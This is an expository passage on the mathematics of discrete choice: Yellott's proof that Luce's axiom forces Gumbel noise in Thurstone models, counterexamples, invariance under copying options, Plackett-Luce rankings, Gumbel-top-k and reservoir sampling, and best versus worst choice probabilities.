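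**The joint distribution of the differences.** Option 1 wins the menu of three when $X_2 - X_1$ is below $x = u_1 - u_2$ and $X_3 - X_1$ is below $y = u_1 - u_3$. Luce's formula gives the probability of this as $v_1/(v_1 + v_2 + v_3)$, so

$$P(X_2 - X_1 \le x,\; X_3 - X_1 \le y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x} + e^{-y}}.$$

In the running example, $e^{-x}$ is 0.6 and $e^{-y}$ is 0.4, and the formula gives 0.5. The scores can take any values, so the equation holds for all $x$ and $y$ and therefore determines the joint distribution of the two differences. Standard Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom with the same scores, so its two differences have the same joint distribution.

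**An equation for characteristic functions.** For any real $s$ and $t$,

$$s(X_2 - X_1) + t(X_3 - X_1) = sX_2 + tX_3 - (s + t)X_1.$$

The three noise terms are independent, so the joint characteristic function of the two differences is the product $f(s)f(t)f(-s-t)$. If $g$ is the characteristic function of standard Gumbel noise, then

$$f(s)\,f(t)\,f(-s-t) = g(s)\,g(t)\,g(-s-t).$$

**Division.** We would like to divide one side by the other, which requires that $g$ is never zero. A Gumbel variable is $-\log V$ for an exponential variable $V$, so $g(t)$ is the average of $V^{-it}$, which is the gamma function at $1 - it$. A standard identity for the gamma function gives

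$$|g(t)|^2 = \frac{\pi t}{\sinh \pi t},$$

where $\sinh \pi t$ stands for $(e^{\pi t} - e^{-\pi t})/2$. The right side is positive for every $t$, with the limiting value 1 at $t = 0$. Setting $t = 0$ in the equation for $f$ and $g$ shows that $|f(s)| = |g(s)|$, so $f$ is never zero either. We can now define $h = f/g$, which always has size 1, and the equation becomes

$$h(s)\,h(t)\,h(-s-t) = 1.$$

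Reversing the sign of the argument reverses the angle of $h$, so $h(-s-t) = 1/h(s+t)$. Therefore $h(s + t) = h(s)h(t)$.

As $t$ moves away from 0, the point $h(t)$ moves continuously around the circle, starting from 1. Let $\theta(t)$ be the angle it has turned through. Multiplying points on the circle adds their angles, so $\theta(s + t) = \theta(s) + \theta(t)$. This is Cauchy's equation again, and its only continuous solutions are straight lines through the origin, so $\theta(t) = bt$ for some constant $b$.

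Therefore $f(t) = e^{ibt}g(t)$, which is the characteristic function of a standard Gumbel variable shifted by $b$. Undoing the multiplication by $a$ gives Gumbel noise with scale $1/a$.

The menu of three thus recovers the angles that the pairs had lost, because it gives the difference between the angle at $s + t$ and the sum of the angles at $s$ and $t$. Adding a multiple of $t$ to the angle at each $t$ leaves this difference unchanged, but that only shifts the noise, which has no effect on any choice.

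The proof does not assume that the competing noise has a density, a mean or a characteristic function without zeros. The choice probabilities for pairs of options already imply that the characteristic function has no zeros. Yellott extends the division argument to any two Thurstone models, as long as one of them has noise whose characteristic function is never zero. Normal, exponential and gamma noise all meet this condition, so an experiment with three options can in principle identify each of them.

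### Two other routes to the same result

After working out his proof, Yellott learned that Kotlarski had published the central step in 1966. Kotlarski went further in his 1967 paper, showing that if two ratios of three independent positive variables have a certain joint distribution, the variables must be gamma variables. Exponential variables are a special case, and their negative logarithms give Gumbel noise. The journal received the 1967 paper, which doesn't mention choice, in February 1965, the year Luce and Suppes wrote that nobody had yet found a proof of their conjecture.

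Daniel McFadden, an economist, published an independent proof in 1974. According to Yellott, it needs an additional assumption, that the noise is translation complete. Roughly, this means that if a function averages to zero over the noise, and over every shifted copy of it, the function itself must be zero. Heckman (2023), in *Conditional Logit Models*, lists the same condition alongside Luce's axioms. (Heckman calls the Gumbel distribution the Weibull, a habit in older econometrics that invites confusion with the family of bounded variables.)

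The following argument shows what such a condition can do. Suppose an option with score $u$ faces $k$ rivals with score 0, and scale the noise so that Luce's weights are the exponentials of the scores. Under the axiom, the option's chance is $e^u/(e^u + k)$, which is also its chance against a single rival with score $\log k$. So for every $u$,

$$E\left[F(X + u)^k\right] = E\left[F(X + u - \log k)\right].$$

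This equates two averages, and translation completeness then implies that the functions themselves are equal: $F(x)^k = F(x - \log k)$. Only Gumbel distributions satisfy this condition of stability under shifts. The argument uses menus of every size, while Yellott's requires only three options.

The extra assumption of translation completeness is harmless. It holds if the noise's characteristic function is never zero, and Luce's axiom for pairs already guarantees this. Yellott's first proof, from 1971, made a different unnecessary assumption, about the density of $e^{-X}$ near zero.

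### Two noises that three options cannot separate

In 1977 Yellott also made the broader conjecture that any two Thurstone models that are equivalent for three options must have the same noise, up to shift and scale, whether or not Luce's axiom holds. He proved this only for cases where division was possible, and a year later he found a counterexample to the general claim.

Yellott (1978), in *On a Functional Equation Related to Thurstone Models*, considers noise with these two densities:

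$$p(x) = \left(\frac{\sin \pi x}{\pi x}\right)^2 (1 + \cos 10\pi x), \qquad q(x) = \left(\frac{\sin \pi x}{\pi x}\right)^2 (1 + \sin 10\pi x).$$

Both densities have the same outline, highest at zero, with ripples 0.2 apart. In the second density, only the ripples are shifted, by 0.05 to the right. Only the first density is symmetric, so no shift or change of scale turns one into the other.

We measure frequency in cycles per unit of $x$, so a frequency of 5 corresponds to $t = 10\pi$. The characteristic function of the first noise is zero outside three frequency intervals, which run from -6 to -4, from -1 to 1 and from 4 to 6. The characteristic function of the second noise has the same magnitude everywhere and the same phase on the middle interval. On the outer intervals, its phase differs from the first's by a quarter turn, in opposite directions on the two sides.

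The equation for three options multiplies the values at three frequencies that add up to zero. If any frequency lies off the islands, both sides are zero. Otherwise, either all three lie on the middle island, where the functions agree, or one lies on each island and the two quarter turns cancel. So the equation always holds, and no experiment with three options can distinguish the two models.

The cancellation fails at six options. A frequency of 4.5 on the right-hand island can balance five frequencies of -0.9 on the middle one, which leaves a single quarter turn with nothing to cancel it. That takes six frequencies, so the two models agree on menus of up to five options. Rockwell and Yellott (1979), in *A note on equivalent Thurstone models*, prove that for every $n$ there are two models that are equivalent for $n$ options but not for $n + 1$. But Yellott had shown in 1977 that no two different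 noises can agree for every number of options.

The counterexample relies on gaps between the islands, where the characteristic functions are zero, so it doesn't affect the Gumbel result. In the proof, the angle of $h$ had to change at a constant rate as $t$ moved along the line. But $h$ is undefined in a gap, so its angle can start afresh on the next island. The Gumbel characteristic function is never zero. Any noise that gives the same choice probabilities for pairs must have a characteristic function with the same absolute value everywhere, so that function is never zero either.

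The rippled densities are also odd candidates for a theory of choice, because their tails fall off so slowly that the noise has no mean. Yellott's 1977 paper had already shown that a counterexample could not use noise whose distribution is determined by its moments, a class that includes most distributions anyone would think of using.

However, the theorem concerns exact probabilities. The magnitude of the Gumbel characteristic function is about 0.002 at $t = 5$, so noise whose characteristic function differs from it mainly at higher values of $t$ would produce almost the same choice probabilities. A finite experiment that agrees closely with Luce's axiom therefore doesn't show that the noise has a Gumbel distribution, even if we accept the Thurstone model.

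### One score for every menu

The theorem still allows other noise to reproduce any single list of positive probabilities, as exponential noise did for the running example. An option's chance of winning approaches zero as we lower its score, and the chances change continuously with the scores, so some list of scores gives the probabilities we want. In general we have to solve for all the scores together.

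For example, mirror-image Gumbel noise gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the full menu if the scores are 0, -0.440 and -0.737. Keeping the same ratios when only two of the options are offered requires scores of 0, -0.511 and -0.916, so no single list of scores works for every menu.

| Menu | Option | Luce's axiom | Mirror image, scores fitted to pairs | Mirror image, scores fitted to full menu |
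|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.608 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.676 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.574 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0.300 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.200 |

If the scores can change from menu to menu, either mirror-image noise or normal noise can fit all the probabilities in the table. But then the scores no longer describe the options alone, which violates the first premise of the Thurstone model.

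The theorem establishes what the noise must be if a Thurstone model is true, but it doesn't show that people whose choices satisfy Luce's axiom are adding Gumbel noise to anything. Yellott observes that the noise would be "redundant excess baggage" for someone who started from the axiom, since the axiom makes the same predictions without it.

The theorem explains why the noise used for random sampling must be Gumbel. Suppose a rule computes each option's score from that option's weight alone, adds independent noise from one fixed distribution, and chooses the option with the largest total. Suppose also that, for every list of two or three positive weights, it chooses each option with probability exactly equal to its share of the total weight. The lists of two require the score to be a multiple of the logarithm of the weight, plus a constant. Since the logarithm takes every real value, so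 can the scores, and the theorem then applies, so the noise must be Gumbel. With any other noise, exact sampling requires an option's score to depend on the other weights in the list, and changing one weight can mean recalculating all the scores.

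## Why should max-stability and Luce's axiom pick out the same distribution?

Luce's axiom is connected to max-stability, a property of the largest of several noise terms, through menus that contain $k$ identical copies of every option. The axiom predicts that this copying doesn't change how often each option is chosen, counting all its copies together. Among the copies of an option, only the one with the largest noise term can be chosen, so the noise that matters is the largest of $k$ terms. For the choice probabilities to stay the same, the largest of $k$ noise terms must have the same effect on choices as a single term. Yellott proved in 1977 that, in a Thurstone model, only Gumbel noise meets this requirement.

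### Copying every option equally

In Yellott's example, a person chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. Suppose the person is instead offered $k$ identical cups of coffee, $k$ of tea and $k$ glasses of milk, and still takes only one drink. If only the desirability of the drinks matters, the total probability of choosing coffee should be the same for every $k$. Yellott calls this property invariance under uniform expansion of the choice set.

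Luce's axiom implies the invariance. Identical cups have equal weights, so the chance of choosing some copy of option $i$ is

$$\frac{k v_i}{k v_1 + \dots + k v_n} = \frac{v_i}{v_1 + \dots + v_n}.$$

In the running example, four copies of each option have total weights of 2, 1.2 and 0.8, so the probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The invariance does not imply Luce's axiom. Suppose a person first decides on a kind of drink and then takes any cup of that kind. The number of cups makes no difference, whatever the probabilities of the kinds, so the person's choices satisfy the invariance. But if the person always takes tea when they would have chosen milk and there is none, their choices violate Luce's axiom.

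*Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (Ragain and Ugander, 2016) describes a less artificial case. A chooser's attention moves at random between the options on the menu, at a fixed rate for each ordered pair, and the probability of choosing an option is the long-run share of time spent on it. With $k$ copies of every option, there are $k$ times as many places to move to, so attention moves between kinds of option $k$ times as fast, and the share of time spent on each kind stays the same.

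In Ragain and Ugander's example, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, each with probability 0.8. When all three are on the menu, each is chosen with probability 1/3 by symmetry. Luce's axiom rules out such a cycle. No Thurstone model can reproduce these probabilities either, because adding paper to a menu of rock and scissors raises the chance of scissors from 0.2 to 1/3, and in a Thurstone model a new option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. On two datasets of travel choices from San Francisco, Ragain and Ugander's model predicted behaviour significantly better than Luce's formula.

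### From copies to Gumbel noise

In a Thurstone model, each copy of option $i$ has the score $u_i$ and its own independent noise. The best of the $k$ copies has the total

$$u_i + \max(X_{i1}, \dots, X_{ik}).$$

If one noise term has distribution function $F$, the maximum of $k$ independent terms has distribution function $F^k$. Choosing among $k$ copies of every option is therefore equivalent to choosing among the original options with the same scores and noise drawn from $F^k$.

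Invariance requires $F$ and $F^k$ to give the same choice probabilities for all scores and any number of options. As we saw in the previous section, two Thurstone models can agree for every number of options only if their noise is the same up to shift and scale. So for each $k$ there are constants $a_k > 0$ and $b_k$ such that

$$F(x)^k = F(a_k x + b_k).$$

This is max-stability in its usual form, which also allows Fréchet and reversed Weibull noise.

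Choices between pairs of options rule out those two. Let $D(u)$ be the chance that an option with a lead of $u$ beats a single rival. With $k$ copies of each option, the noise is rescaled by $1/a_k$, so the chance becomes $D(a_k u)$. Invariance requires $D(a_k u) = D(u)$, and since $D$ is strictly increasing, $a_k$ must be 1. Taking the maximum can therefore shift the noise but not rescale it, and we have already shown that only Gumbel noise has this property.

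Copying stretches Fréchet noise but leaves the scores unchanged. This is equivalent to raising the temperature, so the choices become more even. Copying shrinks reversed Weibull noise, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature.

Within Thurstone models, then, the invariance implies Gumbel noise, Gumbel noise implies Luce's axiom, and the axiom implies the invariance.

### Two options are enough

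Yellott wanted to weaken the premise to cover only expansions of three-option menus. His intended proof relied on the conjecture that three options always identify the noise, but he disproved it a year later with the rippled densities. A different argument avoids the conjecture and works with only two options, provided that the invariance holds for every $k$ and every gap between the two options' scores.

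Suppose option 1 leads option 2 by $d$, which may be negative, and wins with the same probability $q$ for every $k$. It wins if option 2's largest noise term is less than its own largest plus $d$, so

$$q = \int F(x+d)^k \, d\left(F(x)^k\right).$$

Let $t = -\log F(x)$, and let $A(t)$ be $-\log F(x) - \log F(x+d)$ at the corresponding $x$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{q}{k} = \int_0^\infty e^{-kA(t)}\,dt.$$

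The straight line $A(t) = t/q$ satisfies this for every $k$. No other increasing function does. Up to a constant factor, the integrals for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ are the moments of a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and the moments of a distribution on a bounded interval determine it completely. Substituting the line back in gives

$$F(x+d) = F(x)^{(1-q)/q}.$$

For weights 0.6 and 0.4, the exponent is 2/3. Every whole-number exponent $k$ also occurs, at the gap where option 1 wins with probability $1/(k+1)$. So $F^k$ is a shifted copy of $F$ for every whole number $k$, which means the noise is Gumbel.

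### What copying does to other noise

The table compares two options with weights 0.6 and 0.4, whose scores are the logarithms of those weights. Option 1's score is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.405, however many copies there are. The table gives the chance that some copy of option 2 wins. The uniform, normal and exponential noise have a standard deviation of 1, and the other distributions are in their standard forms.

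| Noise | 1 copy each | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.390 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Mirror-image Gumbel | 0.400 | 0.244 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.387 | 0.309 | 0.196 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.333 | 0.395 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| Cauchy | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Option 2 wins when its largest noise term exceeds option 1's by more than 0.405. The limit therefore depends on whether the spread of the maximum shrinks, levels off or grows as $k$ increases.

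**Bounded noise.** The uniform noise covers an interval 3.46 wide. Option 2 can win only if all of option 1's noise terms fall at least 0.405 below the upper limit. Each does so with probability 0.883, so option 2's chance of winning is less than $0.883^k$, which is below one in 200,000 for a hundred copies. Yellott uses the same reasoning for any noise confined to a finite interval. As the number of copies grows, the maxima approach the upper limit, and the probability that the option with the highest score wins approaches 1.

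**Normal noise** has no upper limit, but the spread of the largest of $k$ terms still shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. At a height $x$ far out in the tail, the chance of exceeding $x + h$ is roughly $e^{-xh}$ times the chance of exceeding $x$, so the tail there resembles that of an exponential variable with mean $1/x$. The maximum lies near $x = \sqrt{2\log k}$, so its spread is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{2 \log k}$. Its standard deviation falls from 1 for a single term to 0.59 for ten and 0.35 for a thousand. Option 2 still wins 11 percent of the time with a million copies of each option.

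Markups in economics show the same slow shrinkage. In *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016) study markets where each consumer's taste for each firm's product includes random noise. When there are many firms, the markup a firm can charge is proportional to the expected gap between the highest and second-highest noise terms. With normal noise, going from 10 firms to 1,000 only about halves the markup, and with a million firms it is still about a third of its 10-firm level.

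The mirror image of the Gumbel distribution also matches Luce's axiom on pairs, but its upper tail is thinner than the normal's, so the spread of its maximum shrinks faster as alternatives are added. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) reports that, for menus in general, choice probabilities under Gumbel noise and its mirror image differ more as the number of alternatives grows.

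With exponential noise and one copy of each option, option 2 wins with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-0.405}$, or 1/3. With $k$ copies of each, the largest noise term minus $\log k$ approaches a standard Gumbel variable, as in the light-bulb example. The shift of $\log k$ is the same for both options and cancels, so the choice approaches the Gumbel-max rule and option 2's chance approaches 0.4, with a remaining error of roughly $0.048/k$. The gap between the two largest noise terms is the wait between the last two bulbs to fail, which averages exactly 1 for any number of terms.

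**Heavy-tailed noise.** A standard Cauchy variable exceeds a large $x$ with probability about $1/(\pi x)$, so the largest of $k$ copies and its spread both grow in proportion to $k$. With a thousand copies, the median of the maximum is about 459. A lead of 0.405 hardly matters on that scale, so each option wins about half the time. In the markets that Gabaix and colleagues study, such noise makes markups rise as more firms enter.

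The maximum needs a stable spread as well as a Gumbel shape in the limit. The maxima of normal, exponential and lognormal variables all approach that shape after shifting and rescaling. But the spread shrinks to zero for the normal, so option 2's chance approaches 0, and grows without limit for the lognormal, so the chance approaches 1/2. Of the three, only the exponential needs no rescaling. If we shrank the scores in step with the spread of the normal maxima, the choices would approach Luce's formula there too. But that would violate the invariance, because adding more cups of coffee should not change the score of coffee.

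### How plausible is the premise?

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), a survey of ways to derive Luce's formula for pairs, includes uniform expansion among the motivations for Luce's axiom. Uniform expansion is appealing because it is a much weaker assumption than the axiom. Under the axiom, duplicating only option 3 in the running example raises that option's combined probability from 0.2 to 1/3 and cuts option 1's from 0.5 to 0.417. Debreu objected to this kind of prediction with his example of a second recording of a symphony. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) measures the same effect, which it calls option splitting, in automated decision models that use a softmax. Uniform expansion doesn't cover such cases, so one can agree with Debreu and still accept it.

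However, anyone who accepts both uniform expansion and a Thurstone model has to accept the whole axiom, including its prediction for a single duplicate. This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that identical copies receive independent noise. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what the noise represents. If the noise is a passing error in judging each cup, it makes sense for each cup to have its own. If the noise is how much the person happens to want coffee today, all the cups of coffee should share it. The best of $k$ cups is then no better than one cup, so every kind of noise satisfies the invariance.

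Noise can also be partly shared. Suppose all cups of a kind share one random amount, drawn from any distribution, and each cup adds its own independent Gumbel noise. With $k$ cups of each kind, the best total of every kind rises by $\log k$ on average and its spread is unchanged, so the invariance holds. But the combined noise of a single cup is generally not Gumbel, and Luce's axiom then fails on menus of single cups.

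Ragain and Ugander doubt the premise for sports, where a competitor may win only through occasional good days. If a steady runner always finishes in the same time and an erratic runner beats that time on one day in ten, the erratic runner wins 10 percent of their races. In a race between ten such steady runners and ten erratic ones whose good days are independent, one of the erratic runners wins 65 percent of the time, because only one of them needs to have a good day.

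## Does the rule still hold for rankings, for several winners and for the lowest score?

If we sort all the totals from largest to smallest, we get a random ranking. The formula for a single choice applies to each place in turn, starting from the top, among the options that remain. The probability that an option has the smallest total follows a different formula, because the Gumbel distribution is not symmetric.

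### Sorting the totals

The Plackett-Luce distribution, named after the statistician R. L. Plackett and Luce, builds a ranking out of successive choices. We choose the first option with probability proportional to its weight, remove it, renormalise the remaining weights, choose the second option in the same way, and continue until none are left. The probability of the ranking $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_n$ is therefore

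$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{w_{i_j}}{w_{i_j} + w_{i_{j+1}} + \dots + w_{i_n}}.$$

In the hand-worked draw, the totals put option 2 first, option 1 second and option 3 last. The formula gives this ranking a probability of 0.3 × 0.5/0.7, or 0.214.

To prove that sorting the totals produces these probabilities, suppose we have filled the first few places and the last total we used was $x$. All this tells us about the remaining options is that the largest of their totals is below $x$, which, as we have seen, doesn't affect which of them has it. Each remaining option therefore still comes next with probability equal to its share of the remaining weight. This share doesn't depend on $x$, so the probability of the whole ranking is the product of the shares. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, prove the result this way. (In the race between alarms, the ranking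 is just the order in which they ring.)

A program can therefore draw a whole ranking with one sort. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) uses this method to rank documents for a query. *PLR* (2026) uses it to search for a good order for the examples in a language model's prompt. It draws many orders, keeps the best, refits the weights to them and repeats.

*A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* (Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, 2020) derives the Plackett-Luce distribution from a condition called independence from the past. Under this condition, learning which options took the top places, and in what order, doesn't change the probabilities for the relative order of the rest. For example, we saw that option 1 still has a 0.625 chance of ranking above option 2 when option 3 comes first. There is no matching independence from the future, because learning which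 options came last can change the probabilities. If option 3 came last, this chance falls to 0.3/0.514, or 0.583.

For random rankings in general, the rankings can reveal more about the noise than choices do. Four options have 24 possible rankings. Suppose the 12 that can be reached from the order 1, 2, 3, 4 by an even number of swaps each have probability 1/12, and the other 12 never occur. Someone who always takes the highest-ranked option on the menu then chooses each option on any menu equally often, just as if all 24 rankings were equally likely.

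Yellott gave a similar example in 1980 and proved that no such example exists among Thurstone models. If two of these models give the same choice probabilities among $n$ options for all possible scores, they also give the same ranking probabilities for those options. This is because the choice probabilities over all possible scores determine the joint distribution of the differences between the noise terms, and a ranking depends only on those differences and the scores. So the rippled densities that give the same choice probabilities for five options also give the same ranking probabilities for five options.

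### Several winners

If we stop the sort after $k$ places, we have an ordered sample of $k$ options without replacement. Kool and colleagues call this the Gumbel-top-$k$ trick and credit the observation to a 2014 blog post by Tim Vieira.

Computer scientists already had the same method in another form. *Weighted random sampling with a reservoir* (Efraimidis and Spirakis, 2006) gives each item the key $U^{1/w}$, where $U$ is a fresh uniform number and $w$ is the item's weight, and keeps the $k$ items with the largest keys. The logarithm of the key is $(\log U)/w$, which is minus the ringing time of the item's alarm. The items with the largest keys are therefore the ones whose alarms ring first, and these also have the largest Gumbel totals.

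| Option | Uniform number | Key | Gumbel total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | $0.20^{2}$ = 0.040 | -1.169 |
| 2 | 0.90 | $0.90^{3.33}$ = 0.704 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.50 | $0.50^{5}$ = 0.031 | -1.243 |

The method suits a stream of items when the stream's length and total weight are not known in advance. A program keeps a "reservoir" of the $k$ items with the largest keys so far, and a new item replaces the one with the smallest key if the new item's key is larger.

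Most items in a long stream fail this test, and a program can skip them without drawing a number for each. Let $t$ be the latest ringing time in the reservoir. A run of new items with total weight $S$ contains no ring before $t$ with probability $e^{-St}$. The program can therefore draw one exponential variable with mean 1, divide it by $t$, and add up the weights of new items until the total exceeds the result. The item that takes the total past this amount enters the reservoir, and those before it are skipped. Efraimidis (2010), in *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*, reports that if the weights come independently from a common distribution, skipping items this way reduces the random numbers needed for $n$ items from order $n$ to order $k\log(n/k)$.

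Kool and colleagues apply the rule to models that generate text token by token. Such a model assigns a probability to every complete sequence, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so there are too many to list. They arrange the sequences in a tree whose branches are unfinished sequences. Because Gumbel variables are closed under maxima, the largest total among the completions of an unfinished sequence is also a Gumbel variable, located at the logarithm of that sequence's probability. Their algorithm, stochastic beam search, draws these maxima from the root of the tree outwards.

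At each branching point, the largest of the new maxima has to equal the one already drawn for the parent. The algorithm therefore draws fresh totals for the branches and shifts all their ringing times by the same amount, so that the earliest matches the parent's. At each level it keeps only the $k$ branches with the largest maxima. The discarded branches can't contain any of the top $k$ sequences, because each branch it keeps contains a complete sequence with a larger total than anything in a discarded branch. The algorithm produces an exact sample of $k$ different sequences, and the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to $k$ and the sequence length.

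Sampling $k$ unfinished sequences afresh at every step would not work. An unlikely opening would have to be sampled again each time the sequence grew, so its completions would appear much less often than the model's probabilities imply.

### How often each option is included

An option with twice the weight does not appear in the sample twice as often. In the running example, option 1 is among the top two if it comes first, or if it comes second behind option 2 or option 3. These cases have probabilities 0.5, 0.214 and 0.125, which add up to 0.839.

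| Option | Among the two largest totals | Proportional to weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.839 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.486 | 0.400 |

Sampling without replacement brings the options' chances of being included closer together, since each option can fill only one place. Kool and colleagues note the extreme case, in which a sample of all the options includes each with probability 1, whatever its weight.

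Inclusion in proportion to weight is a different sampling problem, and it sometimes has no solution. Here it would require option 1 to be in every sample of two. With Efraimidis's weights of 1, 1, 1 and 4, the heaviest item would need an inclusion probability of 8/7. When no item is too heavy, an algorithm by Chao solves the problem for streams. Each new item enters with probability $k$ times its share of the weight so far, and replaces a randomly chosen member of the sample. (Efraimidis's sketch of the algorithm omits the factor $k$.)

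Confusing the two problems is a common mistake, according to the statistics blog post *Another way to not sample without replacement* (2024). The post draws 100,000 samples of three from seven items, both with the keys and with R's weighted sampling function, which makes successive choices. The two methods agree. An item with a quarter of the total weight appears in about 65 percent of the samples, but inclusion in proportion to weight would require 75 percent.

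Estimates based on such a sample therefore need a correction. Suppose each option has a value $f_i$, and we want the average of these values under the original probabilities $p_i$. Let $\kappa$ be the largest total that missed the sample. Kool and colleagues estimate the average by adding up

$$\frac{p_i f_i}{1 - \exp(-p_i e^{-\kappa})}$$

over the sampled options. The denominator is the probability that option $i$'s total exceeds $\kappa$. They prove, adapting earlier work on what is called priority sampling, that the estimate is right on average. In the hand-worked draw with two winners, $\kappa$ is -1.243 and the denominators are 0.823 for option 1 and 0.646 for option 2. If every $f_i$ is 1, the estimate is 0.607 + 0.464 = 1.071, and the true value is 1.

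### The lowest total

When two of the three options are sampled, the one left out has the smallest total. Options 1, 2 and 3 therefore come last with probabilities 0.161, 0.325 and 0.514. These probabilities are not proportional to $1/w_i$, which would give 0.194, 0.323 and 0.484.

The correct formula comes from counting overlaps. Option 3 fails to come last if it beats option 1 or option 2. Adding the probabilities of those two events counts the draws in which it beats both twice, so

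$$P(3 \text{ last}) = 1 - \frac{0.2}{0.2+0.5} - \frac{0.2}{0.2+0.3} + 0.2 = 0.514.$$

In general, write $W_R$ for the total weight of a set $R$ of rivals and $|R|$ for the number of options in it. Then

$$P(i \text{ last}) = \sum_{R} (-1)^{|R|}\,\frac{w_i}{w_i + W_R},$$

where the sum runs over every set of rivals, including the empty one. de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, prove that the same kind of alternating sum connects best and worst choices for any random ranking, whether or not Luce's formula holds.

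With two options, inverse weights give the correct probability of coming last, because one option comes last exactly when the other wins. With more options, the error can be large. If nine options have weight 1 and a tenth has weight 0.5, the tenth has the lowest total with probability 0.284, while inverse weights give 0.182.

### Ranking from the best or from the worst

Suppose that people sometimes rank from best to worst and sometimes from worst to best. Luce noticed in 1959 that his axiom is hard to reconcile with the natural idea that the direction shouldn't matter. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak extended his result to a theorem in 1960. It combines three conditions:

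- In each direction, choices and rankings come from the same random order of the options.
- People build a ranking out of independent choices, picking the best remaining option each time in one direction and the worst remaining option in the other.
- Each order of the options has the same probability in both directions.

Each condition looks harmless, but together they imply that every option is equally likely to be chosen. By the first two, best choices satisfy Luce's axiom with some weights $v_i$, and worst choices satisfy it with some other weights. Applied to pairs, the third condition makes the weights for worst choices proportional to $1/v_i$. Applied to the order $i$, $j$, $k$, it requires

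$$\frac{v_i}{v_i+v_j+v_k}\cdot\frac{v_j}{v_j+v_k} = \frac{1/v_k}{1/v_i+1/v_j+1/v_k}\cdot\frac{1/v_j}{1/v_i+1/v_j},$$

which simplifies to $v_j^2 = v_i v_k$. This has to hold whichever of the three options is in the middle, so all three weights are equal.

The running example breaks the third condition by small amounts.

| Order, best first | Choosing the best each time | Choosing the worst each time |
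|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.200 | 0.230 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.214 | 0.181 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.086 | 0.116 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.075 | 0.077 |

De Palma and Kilani show that the second condition isn't needed as a separate assumption. If best and worst choices come from a single distribution over rankings and both satisfy Luce's axiom, the options must all be equally likely.

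Yellott found that direction matters because of the shape of the noise. Picking the worst option by the smallest $a_i + G_i$ is the same as picking the largest $-a_i - G_i$, so reversing the direction reverses the noise along with the scores. For three options, only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom, and its mirror image is not Gumbel, so the axiom can't hold in both directions. Reversal leaves symmetric noise, such as normal noise, unchanged. Yellott proves that among kinds of noise whose characteristic function is never zero, only symmetric ones make the direction irrelevant for three or more options. Some asymmetric noise outside that class also makes it irrelevant, but only up to a limited number of options, which is five for the rippled density with the sine.

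He also ran a computer search over rankings of three options and found that the probabilities from the two directions never differ by more than 0.05. He attributed this to the Gumbel distribution's fairly mild asymmetry, and thought the difference would be practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That seems too pessimistic, because with about 1,100 rankings in each direction, the running example's two probabilities that option 1 comes last, 0.161 and 0.194, would be two standard errors apart.

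To make worst choices also follow Luce's formula, we can reverse the scores but not the noise, and choose the largest $-a_i + G_i$. The softmax of the reversed scores then gives exactly the inverse-weight probabilities. Yellott's analysis uses this version for people who rank from the worst. But best and worst choices no longer come from one set of totals. If we used the same three Gumbel numbers for both, the same option would be both best and worst in 63 percent of draws, because a high number makes an option more likely to be picked as either.

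### Fitting choice data with mirrored noise

Mirror-image noise could also better describe how people choose the best option, a possibility Richard Carson, Derrick Sun and Yixiao Sun examine in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*. They came across it by accident, when a sign error in a simulation produced mirror-image noise and the standard model's estimates went wrong as the number of options grew.

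With mirrored noise, an option's probability of winning equals its probability of coming last under Gumbel noise with the sign of every score reversed. The alternating sum therefore gives this probability exactly, although the number of terms doubles with each added option. In one of the paper's examples, shoppers choose among five pairs of running shoes with scores 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 2. Gumbel noise gives the weakest pair 7.6 percent of sales and the strongest 43.7 percent. Mirrored noise gives them 3.2 and 52.7 percent, because its upper tail is thin and a weak option rarely gets the large boost it needs to win.

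Fitting the wrong noise distorts the estimated scores. Carson and colleagues simulated 10,000 people choosing among eight options with mirrored noise, then fitted the standard model. It overestimated the effect of each attribute by about half, because it could match how often the leading option won only with larger gaps between the scores. With 500 simulated choices among five options, the correct model fitted better 93 percent of the time when the noise was mirrored and 88 percent when it was Gumbel.

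They then fitted both models, and a third with normal noise of the same variance, to six well-known datasets. Three record consumers' choices of fishing method, vehicle and cracker brand. The other three each record how a group of power plants chose to comply with limits on nitrogen oxide emissions. All three models have the same number of parameters, so we can compare their log-likelihoods (the logarithm of the probability a fitted model gives to the observed choices) directly.

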